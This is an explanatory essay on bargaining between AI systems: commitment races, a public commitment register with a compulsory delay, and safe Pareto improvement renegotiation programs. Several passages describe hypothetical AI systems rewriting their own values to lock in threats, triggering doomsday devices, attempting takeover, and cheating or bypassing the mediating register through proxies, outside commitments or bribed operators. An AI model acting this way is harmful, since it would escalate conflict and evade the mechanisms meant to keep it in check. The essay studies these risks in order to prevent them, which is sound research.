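# Building AI systems to make commitments through a shared mediator before they can commit on their own

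## How AI systems could lock themselves into conflicting demands

Bargaining between AI systems is a small field within AI safety research that borrows most of its tools from game theory. It studies disputes over resources that people might leave AI systems to resolve, from legal settlements and the allocation of computing power to diplomacy between rival national AI projects. Researchers in the field worry that advanced systems may become able to bind themselves to a threat or demand so firmly that nobody can talk them out of it, and to prove to others that they have done so. If two systems did this at about the same time, and their demands added up to more than there was to share, they could end up in a conflict that neither wanted or could call off. One proposed remedy is to build AI systems, early on, to pass their threats and conditional commitments through a shared mediator. The mediator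 is a third party or mechanism that receives instructions from both sides and fixes their commitments by a rule both know in advance.

Most of the ideas behind this remedy come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and researchers close to it. CLR is a UK charity that studies how to reduce s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, from advanced AI. Its two current research agendas cover malicious traits in language models and bargaining between AI systems.

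### Commitments, and why AI systems might make stronger ones

A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later behaviour, and it is credible if the other party has good reason to believe the agent will keep it. In theory, many threats are not credible. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the standard example of a threatener who demands something and threatens harm if the target refuses. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off and could no longer change the target's mind, so a target who thinks one step ahead ignores the threat. The threatener can make the threat credible by visibly removing the option of backing out or attaching a heavy penalty to it.

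An agent makes a unilateral commitment when it commits on its own, outside any shared procedure. The content of a conditional commitment depends on what the other party has committed to. In the standard example, an agent commits to cooperate if and only if its counterpart has committed to the same strategy. Agents can also use conditional commitments to bargain harder. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes an agent that demands everything if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement.

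*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) observes that reputation and legal contracts can hold people to a promise when others can check afterwards whether they kept it. It is much harder for people to prove how they will make a decision, or to change what they want. An AI system might manage both. CLR's agenda on bargaining, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), gives the example of a system that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. Once the other side has read the instructions and confirmed that the subagent will follow them, it knows that the subagent has no discretion to give way. DiGiovanni also counts a change to a system's own values or decision rule as a commitment. A general who has promised to retaliate may lose his nerve when the time comes. A system could avoid this by rewriting its goals so that it prefers to retaliate.

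This may be difficult in practice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that proving a delegate acts on altered goals takes much insight into how it makes decisions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a CLR post from about 2020, is more doubtful. It suggests that systems built by current methods may stay as opaque to each other as human brains are, and could be worse than people at showing they are honest, because people share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. A system might also change something in its surroundings before opening itself to inspection.

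The same post distinguishes promises from threats. If verifying a commitment takes work from both sides, threats are hard to make credible because the target doesn't want to help. A kidnapper, for example, cannot hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are an exception. They cannot express a complicated trade, but they suit destructive threats well, so some of the most damaging commitments may need the least sophistication. The Soviet Union, for instance, presumably had nuclear control systems that sensor readings alone could trigger.

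### Chicken and the commitment race

Game theorists model this kind of standoff with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026). The table omits Concede, an extra action that the paper gives one player and that a rational player never picks. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

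| | Player 2: Dare | Player 2: Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each player wants to Dare if the other will Swerve (5 beats 3) and to Swerve if the other will Dare (1 beats −9). Suppose a player must choose without knowing the other's choice, and believes the other will Dare with probability p. Daring then has an expected payoff of 5 − 14p and Swerving has one of 3 − 2p, so Daring is better whenever p is below 1/6. If two players each believe there is a 10% chance that the other will Dare, both will Dare with an expected payoff of 3.6, and both will get −9.

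It is hard for the players to agree in advance on how to avoid conflict. They could toss a coin to decide who Swerves, which would give each an average payoff of 3. But a player who thinks the other will Swerve anyway already expects 5, so the coin toss looks worse to them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that a player who doesn't expect the other to Swerve has a reason to pretend they do.

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view, can no longer Swerve, so the other driver's best reply is to Swerve and take 1. Whoever commits first gets 5, so both want to be first. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, applied this to AI. He considers "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past misbehaviour created the situation they are in. He calls such agents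 bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. Among them, whoever commits early controls much of what the others do later. Each agent therefore gains by committing before it has learned or thought very much, although all of them would do better if everybody waited. A commitment counts as early if the agent makes it before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other agent committed first by the clock.

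Two agents can cause a disaster if they commit without knowing each other's commitments, like drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These are two textbook formulas for a fair split, and they can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, they find they have locked themselves into all-out war.

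Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems would see the value of thinking longer, but that the advantage of moving early would push them to commit sooner than is wise. He also gives two reasons to expect more trouble from AI than from people, who seldom carry threats through to a ruinous fight. A machine can make a devastating commitment if it can "just alter the code", and concern for reputation may restrain it less. He does not claim that disaster is the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is big. People still disagree about whether such races put anyone under real time pressure.

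DiGiovanni's agenda includes a version of the problem in which two AI systems contest a resource, and each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it. Each system can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, which we can assume, for illustration, is an hour. System A locks in its demand at noon, so system B can't confirm it until 1:00. At 12:30, B has seen nothing yet and locks in its own demand. By 1:30, each system has verified the other's commitment, and their successors together demand 120% of the resource. If B had waited until 1:00, it would have had to choose between accepting 40% and fighting, and that prospect tempts it to commit early. Faster verification shortens the period in which the systems can make conflicting commitments, but the risk remains as long as there is any delay.

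More transparency may not solve the problem either. Clifton observes that a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice a doomsday device under construction. But in a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen.

### Why a promise to back down does not settle the matter

In a footnote, DiGiovanni considers making the commitments revocable but thinks this may well fail, because each system can foresee how the other will respond to incompatible demands. Each system could commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would ask for less. But if A always takes whatever is left, B can demand 80%, or even 95%. A foresees this and may prefer to keep its demand unconditional and risk conflict. In the Chicken table, a player who reliably Swerves once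 the other has committed to Dare gets 1 and guarantees the other 5.

*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that bargain through programs, each of which can respond to the other. Alice has registered her program on a server they both trust, and Bob could try to avoid a conflict by reading it before committing to his own. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob reads it before committing. She has a reason to do this, because reading it first is some evidence that Bob means to adapt to whatever he finds. Bob can therefore avoid the conflict by reading her program, but he will probably get a worse deal than if he risked committing without reading it and her program accepted his terms.

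Bob might instead have his program lower its demand whenever it detects a clash. Alice can write a clause against that as well. Even if she could not write such clauses, she could watch for Bob to open the server and then lock in a high demand.

Agents in this position may even prefer not to know about each other's commitments. In DiGiovanni's model of bargaining, Alice blocks herself from learning about Bob's commitments to show him that committing early cannot influence her. Bob may do the same, and then each chooses without knowing what the other has committed to.

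DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can count on two very capable systems to reason so similarly that they arrive at the same fair demand without communicating, since systems that share a theory of rational choice can still model the situation differently or attend to different evidence. He does not claim that clashes are inevitable, or that risking one is rational for every agent. Bob's decision depends on his values, his tolerance for risk and how he rates his chances in a fight. But the argument shows that conditional commitments do not by themselves rule out a clash, and neither does a trusted server, which in this example is where Alice catches Bob looking.

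### The proposal and where its parts come from

Under this proposal, AI developers would agree on common bargaining infrastructure, meaning the servers, ledgers, protocols or institutions through which a mediator works. They would build their systems to make threats and conditional commitments only through it. They would do this before the systems can make credible commitments on their own, because once a system has bound itself to a demand, nobody can change that demand. In the 60% example, both demands would reach the mediator before either took effect, so the conflict would be discovered while it could still be addressed. The outcome would then depend on the mediator's rule. If the mediator simply asked the more flexible party to give way, the exploitation problem would return.

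No single document appears to set out this whole design. Its parts come from separate texts with different purposes:

- The bargaining module comes from Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a CLR article. A third party might develop such a module or service, and developers might all adopt it because it performed well, with no joint effort to prevent conflict.
- The commitment register, which imposes a compulsory delay before any commitment binds, comes from *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races*, a research project that Clifton mentored.
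- The common server appears in an appendix to DiGiovanni's agenda, as the setting for a worked example in which two agents submit their negotiating programs at the same time. He does not argue there for building one.

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* comes closest to the full design. It describes a central arbitrator with vastly more computing power than any of the parties, able to examine them and judge whether they mean what they promise. Several parties would build it together so that none could secretly bias it, and people at AI labs could begin the work themselves. A footnote expresses the hope that some minimal rules would keep agents from using the arbitrator for extortion. It would be expensive to run, and the parties would pay for it only as long as the deals it made possible were worth more than it cost. Its use would also be voluntary, and the post does not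 propose that developers train their systems to refrain from committing on their own.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), writing outside CLR, make a related proposal in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. They want mediation when companies and other stakeholders choose which AI agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two parties to a contract negotiation each pick the agent that serves them best and end up with 3.90 apiece, although another pair of agents would have given them 3.91 and 4.23. If a platform bans one of the available tools, the joint total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the party that loses the tool falls to 3.85. Their concern is social welfare, and their examples are ordinary market failures that don't involve threats.

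Much of CLR's work studies commitments that need no mediator. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, analyse agents in games like Chicken whose programs respond directly to one another. Macé and colleagues, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, start from the possibility that advanced systems could verify each other's decision algorithms, for instance by checking source code. The arbitrator is instead meant for systems that cannot read each other well enough to know whether a commitment will hold.

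## A public register of commitments with a compulsory delay

A mediator can catch two conflicting commitments only if it sees both before either takes effect. *Boomerang*, the source of the commitment register mentioned above, is a plan for arranging this. Its author wrote it in SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and it was on the forum LessWrong by July 2023. The blog post gives a set of rules and a worked example, but no proof that rational agents would behave as they do in the example.

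Under the protocol, an agent that wants to make a commitment publishes it on a shared register. The commitment stays provisional for a fixed time, during which the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw it. In some cases the agent can make that decision depend on what others have decided.

### What the register must provide

The author calls the register M and suggests that it could be a powerful international body or a blockchain network such as Ethereum. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and extend by agreed rules, so no single operator can easily rewrite it.

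M must establish an agreed publication time for every commitment, because the protocol treats earlier commitments differently from later ones. It must also make commitments easier, cheaper or more credible than they would be elsewhere. The protocol forbids some commitments, including any that bind immediately, and an agent that wants to make one of those may look for a way to do so outside M. The author thinks this second requirement is the hardest part of the proposal, and hopes that a network effect would lead everyone to use M because everyone else does.

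### The rules, and the races they are meant to prevent

The author accepts that agents will race to publish first. The rules are meant to prevent any later races, so that nothing else depends on an agent's speed or the quality of its connection to M.

The first rule gives every commitment a tentative period of fixed length, after which the commitment freezes. Nobody can shorten this period, because agents would otherwise race to end it as soon as possible.

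The rule would help the two systems in the earlier 60% example, where verification takes an hour. Suppose the tentative period is three hours, A publishes at noon, and B publishes at 12:30. Their demands then freeze at 3:00 and 3:30. By 1:30 both systems know about the conflict and can still withdraw. The tentative period therefore has to be longer than the time the parties need to discover each other's commitments, and should leave them time to think.

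The second rule lets an agent withdraw, or "revert", its commitment during the tentative period, but keeps the agent's final decision secret until the commitment freezes. Without secrecy, each agent would hurry to prove that it had decided not to back down. The agent sends M a hash of its decision before the freeze and reveals the decision afterwards.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives it, or recover the text from the hash except by guessing. The agent sends the hash to fix its decision without showing it. Once the agent reveals the decision, others can hash it themselves and check that the two hashes match. Cryptographers call this a commitment scheme, which Lin, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2007) compare to a sealed envelope.

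Bob could easily guess Alice's decision from its hash, because there are so few options. He can hash "I revert" and "I don't revert" and see which result matches hers. Alice prevents this by adding a salt, a long random string, to her decision before she hashes it. She reveals the salt along with the decision.

Lin and colleagues point out that secrecy is not enough for every purpose. An agent may still be able to copy a commitment it can't read. For example, Alice might submit Bob's hash as her own, wait for him to reveal the decision behind it, and so tie her decision to his. The protocol requires each decision to state which commitments it refers to, which should stop the simplest copying.

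An agent may also want to reveal its own secret decision. Alice would like Bob to know that she has decided to Dare, because he would then have to Swerve. The protocol discourages this by letting anyone who knows a decision before the freeze cancel the commitment, so if Alice showed Bob her decision, he could cancel hers.

Even the timing of a hash can reveal something about an agent's intentions. An agent that sends its hash seconds after publishing its commitment has left itself no time to reconsider, which suggests that it means to keep the commitment. Agents might therefore race to send their hashes. The proposed remedy is for M to refuse hashes until part of the tentative period has passed.

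Another version of the proposal would not use hashes. M would issue a random number at the freeze, and the agent would have to quote it in its final decision, so nobody could finalise a decision early. But a late committer might still Dare, hoping that the news would reach the earlier committer in time to change its mind. M could withhold the late committer's number until the earlier one had decided, but on a busy network where any two commitments might conflict, M would have to delay everybody.

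The third rule lets an agent make its decision conditional on someone else's only if its own commitment freezes after the other's, so only the later party can adapt. If both could adapt, each might write a decision that waits for the other's, and they would again be competing over who has to give way.

### Two drivers and a one-minute delay

*Boomerang* illustrates the rules with a game of Chicken that has harsher payoffs than the version in the previous section. If both drivers Dare, each loses 100. A driver who Dares while the other Swerves gains 10. A driver who Swerves hits a shrubbery and loses 20. The tentative period is one minute, and the drivers have three minutes before they might collide.

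| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice publishes a commitment to Dare, which will freeze at 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob hasn't yet seen Alice's commitment and publishes the same one, which will freeze at 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob sends the hash of a conditional decision: he will revert if Alice doesn't. |
| 0:55 | Alice sends the hash of her decision not to revert. |
| 1:04 | Bob reveals his decision. |
| 1:07 | Alice reveals hers. M makes her commitment binding and then cancels Bob's. |

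Bob now knows that Alice will Dare, so he Swerves. She gets 10 and he gets −20. If they had thrown out real steering wheels at 0:01 and 0:02, each would have lost 100.

Bob could instead decide at 0:53 to Dare whatever Alice does, hoping that she is too scared to keep her commitment, but he gains nothing by this if she cannot see or predict his decision. If Alice reverts and Swerves, Bob gets 10 with either decision. If she doesn't revert, he loses 20 with the conditional decision and 100 with the unconditional one. The author also expects a convention to form in which the first to commit Dares and the second decides conditionally, so anyone who departed from it would only hurt themselves.

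In a game this simple, the drivers could do without the tentative period and commit to Swerve if they turn out to be second, because each knows in advance what the other might commit to. In a real negotiation, the parties may not see that two commitments conflict until they have studied them, especially if many parties commit at about the same time. The tentative period gives them time to study the commitments and withdraw any they made in haste.

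The protocol does not make the outcome fair. In the 60% example, system A would get its 60% because it published first, leaving B with 40%. If A had demanded 95%, B would have to choose between accepting 5% and fighting. Agents still have a reason to publish quickly and ask for a lot. The protocol mainly prevents conflicts that happen because neither side knew what the other had done.

### Adding a side deal

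The outcome in the example is still poor because the drivers chose their commitments with almost no thought. They would do better if both stopped, Bob publicly declared Alice the braver driver, and Bob paid her one unit. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would get −1 instead of −20.

The first three rules obstruct this deal because Alice would have to give up her commitment to Dare before Bob was bound to do anything in return. Her commitment freezes first, so the third rule prevents her from making her decision depend on his.

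A fourth rule therefore lets an agent allow another agent's earlier commitment to depend on its own later one. The earlier agent can refuse this option. Alice benefits from refusing because being unable to respond to Bob makes her commitment more credible and pushes him to Swerve.

With the new rule, Bob publishes his offer at 0:37 and allows Alice's decision to depend on it. At 0:55 Alice sends the hash of a decision to give up her commitment to Dare if Bob goes through with the offer. His offer freezes at 1:37, and at 1:39 he reveals that he is going through with it, because otherwise Alice would Dare and he would get −20. M then binds Bob to the deal and releases Alice from her commitment.

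The drivers can still disagree about the price. Both gain from any payment above 0 and below 20, so Alice might reject an offer of one unit and wait for a better one. If she rejects an offer very late, Bob may not have time to make another. The author suggests a cut-off for new offers and a short wait before anyone can reject one, so everybody knows which offer is last. This reduces the risk of running out of time but may favour Bob, who makes the last offer and could keep it small.

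The fourth rule also lets commitments depend on each other in a circle. Under the simplest proposed remedy, an agent that lets an earlier commitment depend on its own would lose the right to make its decision depend on anything that freezes between those two commitments. This may not be enough when many commitments are linked. Long chains would also need a limit, because each extra link can delay the result. The side deal in the example already moves the final decision from 1:07 to 1:39, which is fine only because the collision is more than a minute away.

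### Ways around the register

In the comments on *Boomerang*, one reader doubted that it applies to any real commitment race. Most of the races this reader knew of involve improvised commitments suited to a particular agent, such as signing a contract with a third party or not bringing any money. The reader also thought Alice would do better with a "real" commitment than with one that Bob could talk her out of. Another commenter replied that Bob cannot force Alice to revert, and that she has little reason to, because her commitment freezes while he can still withdraw his.

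This reply works if both drivers stay on the register, but the delay also exposes Alice to a driver who commits outside it. Suppose Bob sees her tentative commitment at 0:30 and throws out his real steering wheel in front of her. She can still withdraw until 1:01, so she would, because she would rather lose 20 than 100. Bob has a strong reason to do this, since he expects −20 if he follows the rules. A longer tentative period gives the parties more time to find conflicts but also gives Bob more time to commit elsewhere.

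The author conceded that it may be too easy to commit outside the protocol. Agents would not do so, even to commit faster, if the drawbacks were large enough, but the author thought that setting up such a system "would require a crazy amount of cooperation" and suggested starting with a handful of the most important players. Once the system is running, participants could penalise anyone who commits by other means. This works best when the outside commitment is easy to identify, such as a contract written in computer code, and is harder when an agent has only staked its reputation. Imposing penalties also takes resources, and each participant would prefer that the others provide them.

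AI systems might be able to commit in ways that are hard to penalise. They could bypass a public register by using auditable subagents, a possibility that worries the Center on Long-Term Risk, or by rewriting their own values. The wider proposal tries to address this by having developers build AI systems that commit only through the mediator, rather than relying on the network effect alone.

A reputation for ruthlessness could also undermine the protocol. In the example, Alice should keep her commitment unless she thinks the chance that Bob will Dare regardless is above 3 in 11, or about 27%. If Bob is known for doing that, she may back down even though she committed first. To build such a reputation, Bob has to accept some crashes, each of which leaves him 80 worse off than Swerving would. He gains 30 each time a later opponent backs down, so three such opponents more than make up for one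 crash. A company or a state could survive to benefit from this, though a real driver might not.

One option is to make all agents anonymous, but this would also destroy the reputations that help people cooperate. M could instead erase the identity of any agent that behaves ruthlessly, but others would then treat a new identity as a sign of past ruthlessness, which would defeat the purpose. Anonymity would be especially hard to arrange for a few large AI developers that already know each other.

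Bob may not even need a record of past behaviour. One commenter mentions the case where he is verifiably "updateless", meaning that he follows the policy he would have chosen before he learned anything about his situation. If that policy is to Dare even when he comes second, and Alice can verify this, she has a reason to revert, because Bob in effect committed himself before the game began.

The author also describes a way to cheat within the register. Alice announces her decision in public and pays a proxy to salt it, hash it and send it to M in her name. Nobody can use the announcement to cancel her commitment as long as the proxy keeps the salt secret. But if people know the proxy is reliable, they believe her. The author does not know how to stop such proxies.

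Secure hardware could make a good proxy. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot read, and can certify to outsiders which program is running. Alice might not need a proxy if she used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. She could prove to Bob that her hash contains a decision to Dare without revealing the salt. M could treat such a proof as grounds for cancelling her commitment, but some proofs convince only the person they are made for, so Bob could not use one to convince M. The same tools that help AI systems make credible commitments could also help them get around this rule.

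### What attacks on blockchains suggest

Blockchains already support commitments that people attack to gain large sums of money. Many of these commitments are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that carry out their terms automatically. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, use experience with these systems to identify weaknesses in plans for cooperation between AI agents. Several of them work for the Ethereum Foundation or Flashbots, a company that builds tools for ordering Ethereum transactions, and they want more research on blockchain commitments. They argue from examples and do not test AI agents.

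Much of the trouble comes from the operators who put transactions in order. An operator can see what a trader is about to do, simulate the result, and insert its own transaction just before or after the trader's to profit at the trader's expense.

The order of commitments on the register would matter a great deal, because it determines who has to adapt. In the example, Alice publishes one second before Bob, and coming first is worth 30 units to either of them. An operator who saw her commitment arrive could place Bob's ahead of it, and Bob would pay up to 30 units for the swap. The protocol requires agreement on publication times, but that gives little protection if the operators who produce the agreement can sell places in the queue.

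One defence is to put transactions in a random order. *Eating sandwiches* (2023) describes such a protocol for preventing "sandwich" attacks, in which the attacker trades before and after the victim. The operators generate the random order jointly, and each must commit to its contribution before it knows which transactions the order will affect. On a commitment register, randomly ordering almost simultaneous commitments might make speed less important.

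The operators still have to reveal their contributions, and the protocol withholds payment until they do. But *Eating sandwiches* acknowledges that an attack may sometimes be worth more than the payment, in which case an operator may prefer not to reveal its contribution.

The commitment register has a similar weakness. M rejects a commitment if the revealed decision doesn't match the hash, but the rules don't cover an agent that reveals nothing. Suppose M cancels the commitment in that case. Bob could then send an unconditional decision to Dare and reveal it as soon as his commitment freezes at 1:02. If Alice hasn't revealed hers by then, she will want to stay silent, let her commitment lapse and Swerve. She can protect herself by revealing at 1:01, but with only a second to spare, the agents would be racing again and the result would depend on the speed of her connection. If M instead lets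 unrevealed commitments stand, an agent that had decided to revert could change its mind by staying silent.

M could fine agents for staying silent, but Sun and colleagues give a reason to doubt that fines are enough. They say a system can enforce a commitment either by proving cryptographically that an agent has done what it promised or by watching for violations and punishing them. Most existing systems rely on punishment, which works badly when a violation occasionally brings a very large gain. They cite a 2023 case in which this kind of imbalance between gain and penalty led to a $20 million loss. The stakes in a conflict between advanced AI systems could be far larger than any deposit the parties had put down.

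Cryptographic proof avoids this problem but took a lot of computation in 2023. Methods available then could prove that a neural network had run correctly if it was about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but they made the network run 10 to 20 times slower. Better software and hardware were expected to reduce the computation needed.

They also warn that an agent could flood the network with traffic so that a mediator never receives the other side's commitments. On the register, an attacker might keep Bob's decision from arriving before 1:02. Depending on how M treats a missing decision, this would either cancel his commitment or leave him committed to a crash.

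### Who could run it

Operators can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two cars at a crossroads and a mediator that sends them random signals to go fast, go carefully or stop. A driver who follows the signals gets 4.3 on average. A driver who bribes the mediator to make the other car stop gets 7, and the mediator could earn about 2 each time. The bribe is hard to detect because an honest mediator would sometimes send the same signal by chance. Sun and colleagues do not think a long-term reputation is enough to keep a central mediator honest, citing the antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions.

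Spreading the work across many operators makes it harder to bribe all of them but does not prevent collusion. An agent might also pose as several operators, since software can create false identities more easily than people can.

The central arbitrator described earlier is another possibility. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, a version of the same CLR post, suggests that people at AI labs might set it up, or that AI systems might do so soon after deployment. A single agent that others already find unusually trustworthy could also take on the role to gain security or resources. Relying on such an agent seems riskier because it would have its own goals.

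To judge the other agents' intentions, the arbitrator would need to be more capable than they are, but it is unclear by how much. Leskelä points out that researchers had spent years trying to emulate a worm with only 302 neurons and still understood little of how its nervous system works. The arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on an agent's history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The parties might have to bear its cost only until they had made their most valuable agreements, because they might not need it afterwards.

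An alternative that takes fewer resources is to use existing relationships. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, then A and C can verify their agreements through B. Leskelä considers this a rough sketch and doubts that it would apply easily to realistic cases.

The register has a simpler job than the arbitrator, because it only has to record commitments, date them and apply fixed rules. But something still has to make a frozen commitment binding. A blockchain can do this for commitments about money or other assets it controls, but it cannot stop a car, or make a state carry out a threat or honour a treaty. An international body could punish a party that broke its commitment, but only if it had enough power over all the parties. Leskelä leaves such an authority aside, on the grounds that a world with one would no longer have several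 independent powers in any meaningful sense.

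## Conditional bargaining programs submitted to a common server

On the commitment register, the agent that publishes first usually gets its way and the other has to adapt. In another design, both agents submit their bargaining strategies at the same time, as programs that can read each other. Neither agent has to lower its demand. If the demands conflict, the programs search for a less destructive outcome than the one they would otherwise cause. DiGiovanni works through an example in his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the theory behind it comes from research on safe Pareto improvements.

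### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They considered people who send delegates to play a game and cannot put probabilities on how the delegates will play. They asked whether these people could change the delegates' instructions so that everyone was certain to do at least as well as before.

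Suppose two countries' delegates would otherwise go to war over a territory. The countries could instead tell them to hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Each country is then as likely to get the territory as it would be by going to war, but neither has to fight. This works only if the countries agree on each side's chance of winning.

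The formal definition in DiGiovanni's agenda covers more than delegates. Let p be the list of programs that the agents would originally use, one for each agent, and let uᵢ(p) be agent i's payoff when they all run. A transformation f replaces p with a new list of programs, f(p). It is an SPI on a space of programs P if

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p in P.

The payoffs from f(p) weakly Pareto-dominate those from p. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* also requires that some agent do strictly better for some p, which excludes transformations that change nothing.

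The words "every p" matter because the agents may not yet know which programs they will use. They may be unsure how their delegates will bargain, or what they will want after more thought. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, P contains only the ways in which delegates might play the original game. An SPI is then guaranteed to be at least as good as leaving the delegates' instructions alone, but a third set of instructions might suit one of the parties better than the SPI. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for SPIs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to close it by allowing P to contain any conditional commitments.

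Agents can benefit from an SPI without agreeing on a fair split. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which use different formulas for fairness, could disagree about who deserves what and still both prefer a mild conflict to a ruinous one. DiGiovanni is most interested in SPIs that also leave each agent's demand unchanged. Raising demands would make conflict more likely, and lowering them would make the agents easier to exploit.

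### How a renegotiation program works

A renegotiation program keeps its original demand but, if talks fail, accepts a less destructive outcome when the other side proposes the same one. It combines the agent's original bargaining program with a fallback rule, which takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both agents. The pseudocode below simplifies the first algorithm in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

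```
renegotiate(other):
    if other is not a renegotiation program:
        return original(other)

    outcome = result of the two original programs against each other

    if own fallback for outcome == other's fallback for outcome:
        return own part of the fallback
    else:
        return own part of outcome
```

The program first checks whether its counterpart also renegotiates. If the counterpart doesn't, the agent bargains as it would have without the fallback rule. If it does, the program works out the outcome the two original programs would have produced and looks up what each side would accept instead. The agents get the replacement only if both fallback rules return the same one.

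If both agents adopt the same fallback rule, the change is an SPI almost by definition, because the new programs apply a rule that never makes anyone worse off to whatever outcome the old programs would have produced.

### One agent demands 50% and the other 80%

In DiGiovanni's example, AI systems A and B negotiate over the values of a superintelligent successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. They submit their negotiating programs simultaneously to a central server.

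A's original program demands a 50% share of the successor's values, no matter what. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

Each agent could instead submit a renegotiation program. A's still demands 50% and B's still demands 80%. But if the other side also renegotiates and the talks fail, each proposes that they attempt takeover without any doomsday devices. The result depends on what both submit:

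| | B submits its original program | B submits a renegotiation program |
|---|---|---|
| **A submits its original program** | B triggers the doomsday device | B triggers the doomsday device |
| **A submits a renegotiation program** | B triggers the doomsday device | Both attempt takeover without doomsday devices |

Even the best of these outcomes is a struggle for control that one agent will probably lose. The agents have removed only the part of the conflict that was worst for both. They could choose a milder fallback, such as accepting the result of a simulated war, as long as both programs named it. If A proposed a simulated war and B proposed a takeover attempt, B would still trigger the device.

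A never accepts 20% here, and B can't use A's willingness to renegotiate to get the 80% it asked for, because the fallback gives B only a chance to fight for control. With the revocable commitments discussed earlier, by contrast, an agent that gave way after a clash invited its opponent to demand more.

### Why an agent might choose to renegotiate

If everyone uses an SPI, each agent is at least as well off as without one, but each still has to decide whether to take part. An agent may worry that accepting a fallback will reduce its bargaining power.

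DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this in a program game, where each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and returns an action. Much of the earlier work on these games focused on program equilibria, in which no player would gain by switching to another program. DiGiovanni et al. assume only that each player picks the program that looks best given its own beliefs about the other player, and those beliefs may be wrong.

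In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. If both choose Slot 1, the first assistant's principal gets 3 and the second's gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each principal 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant thinks the other will probably give way to a flat demand, so each submits a program that always chooses its own principal's favourite slot. Both principals therefore get 0, but each would have got 1 if the programs had renegotiated to Slot 3.

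To see whether the first assistant risks anything by renegotiating, compare its original program with the renegotiating version of the same program:

- If the second assistant doesn't renegotiate, both versions behave identically.
- If it renegotiates but names a different fallback, both sides carry on with their original programs.
- If it names the same fallback, the first assistant's principal does at least as well as before.

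The renegotiating version therefore never does worse, as long as the second assistant doesn't bargain harder against it just because it is willing to renegotiate. This means an agent has no reason to refuse renegotiation, but it may not have a reason to accept it either. The formal result also assumes that an agent chooses to renegotiate if it expects to do equally well either way.

### Choosing among rival fallbacks

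The agents may now disagree about the fallback. In the territorial dispute, one country might accept only a lottery based on its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on a coin toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it could bring back the original bargaining problem in a new form.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé partly solve this problem by letting each program offer a set of fallbacks. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule known to both agents picks an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one agent without hurting the other. If the sets don't overlap, the original outcome stands.

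In the meeting example, the first assistant could offer its favourite result, worth 3 to its principal and 1 to the other, plus every result that is no better for either principal. The second could do the same with its own favourite. The best result common to both sets gives each principal 1. The assistants reach it without either one dropping its bid for 3 or having to guess the exact fallback the other would name.

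A larger set can also hurt the agent that offers it. Suppose the first assistant adds the result worth 1 to each principal. This may prevent a payoff of 0 against a stubborn counterpart, but against a more generous one, the selection rule might pick the added result over one the first assistant prefers. Each program therefore chooses its set after reading how the other program chooses its own, so the first assistant can add the result only where it would help.

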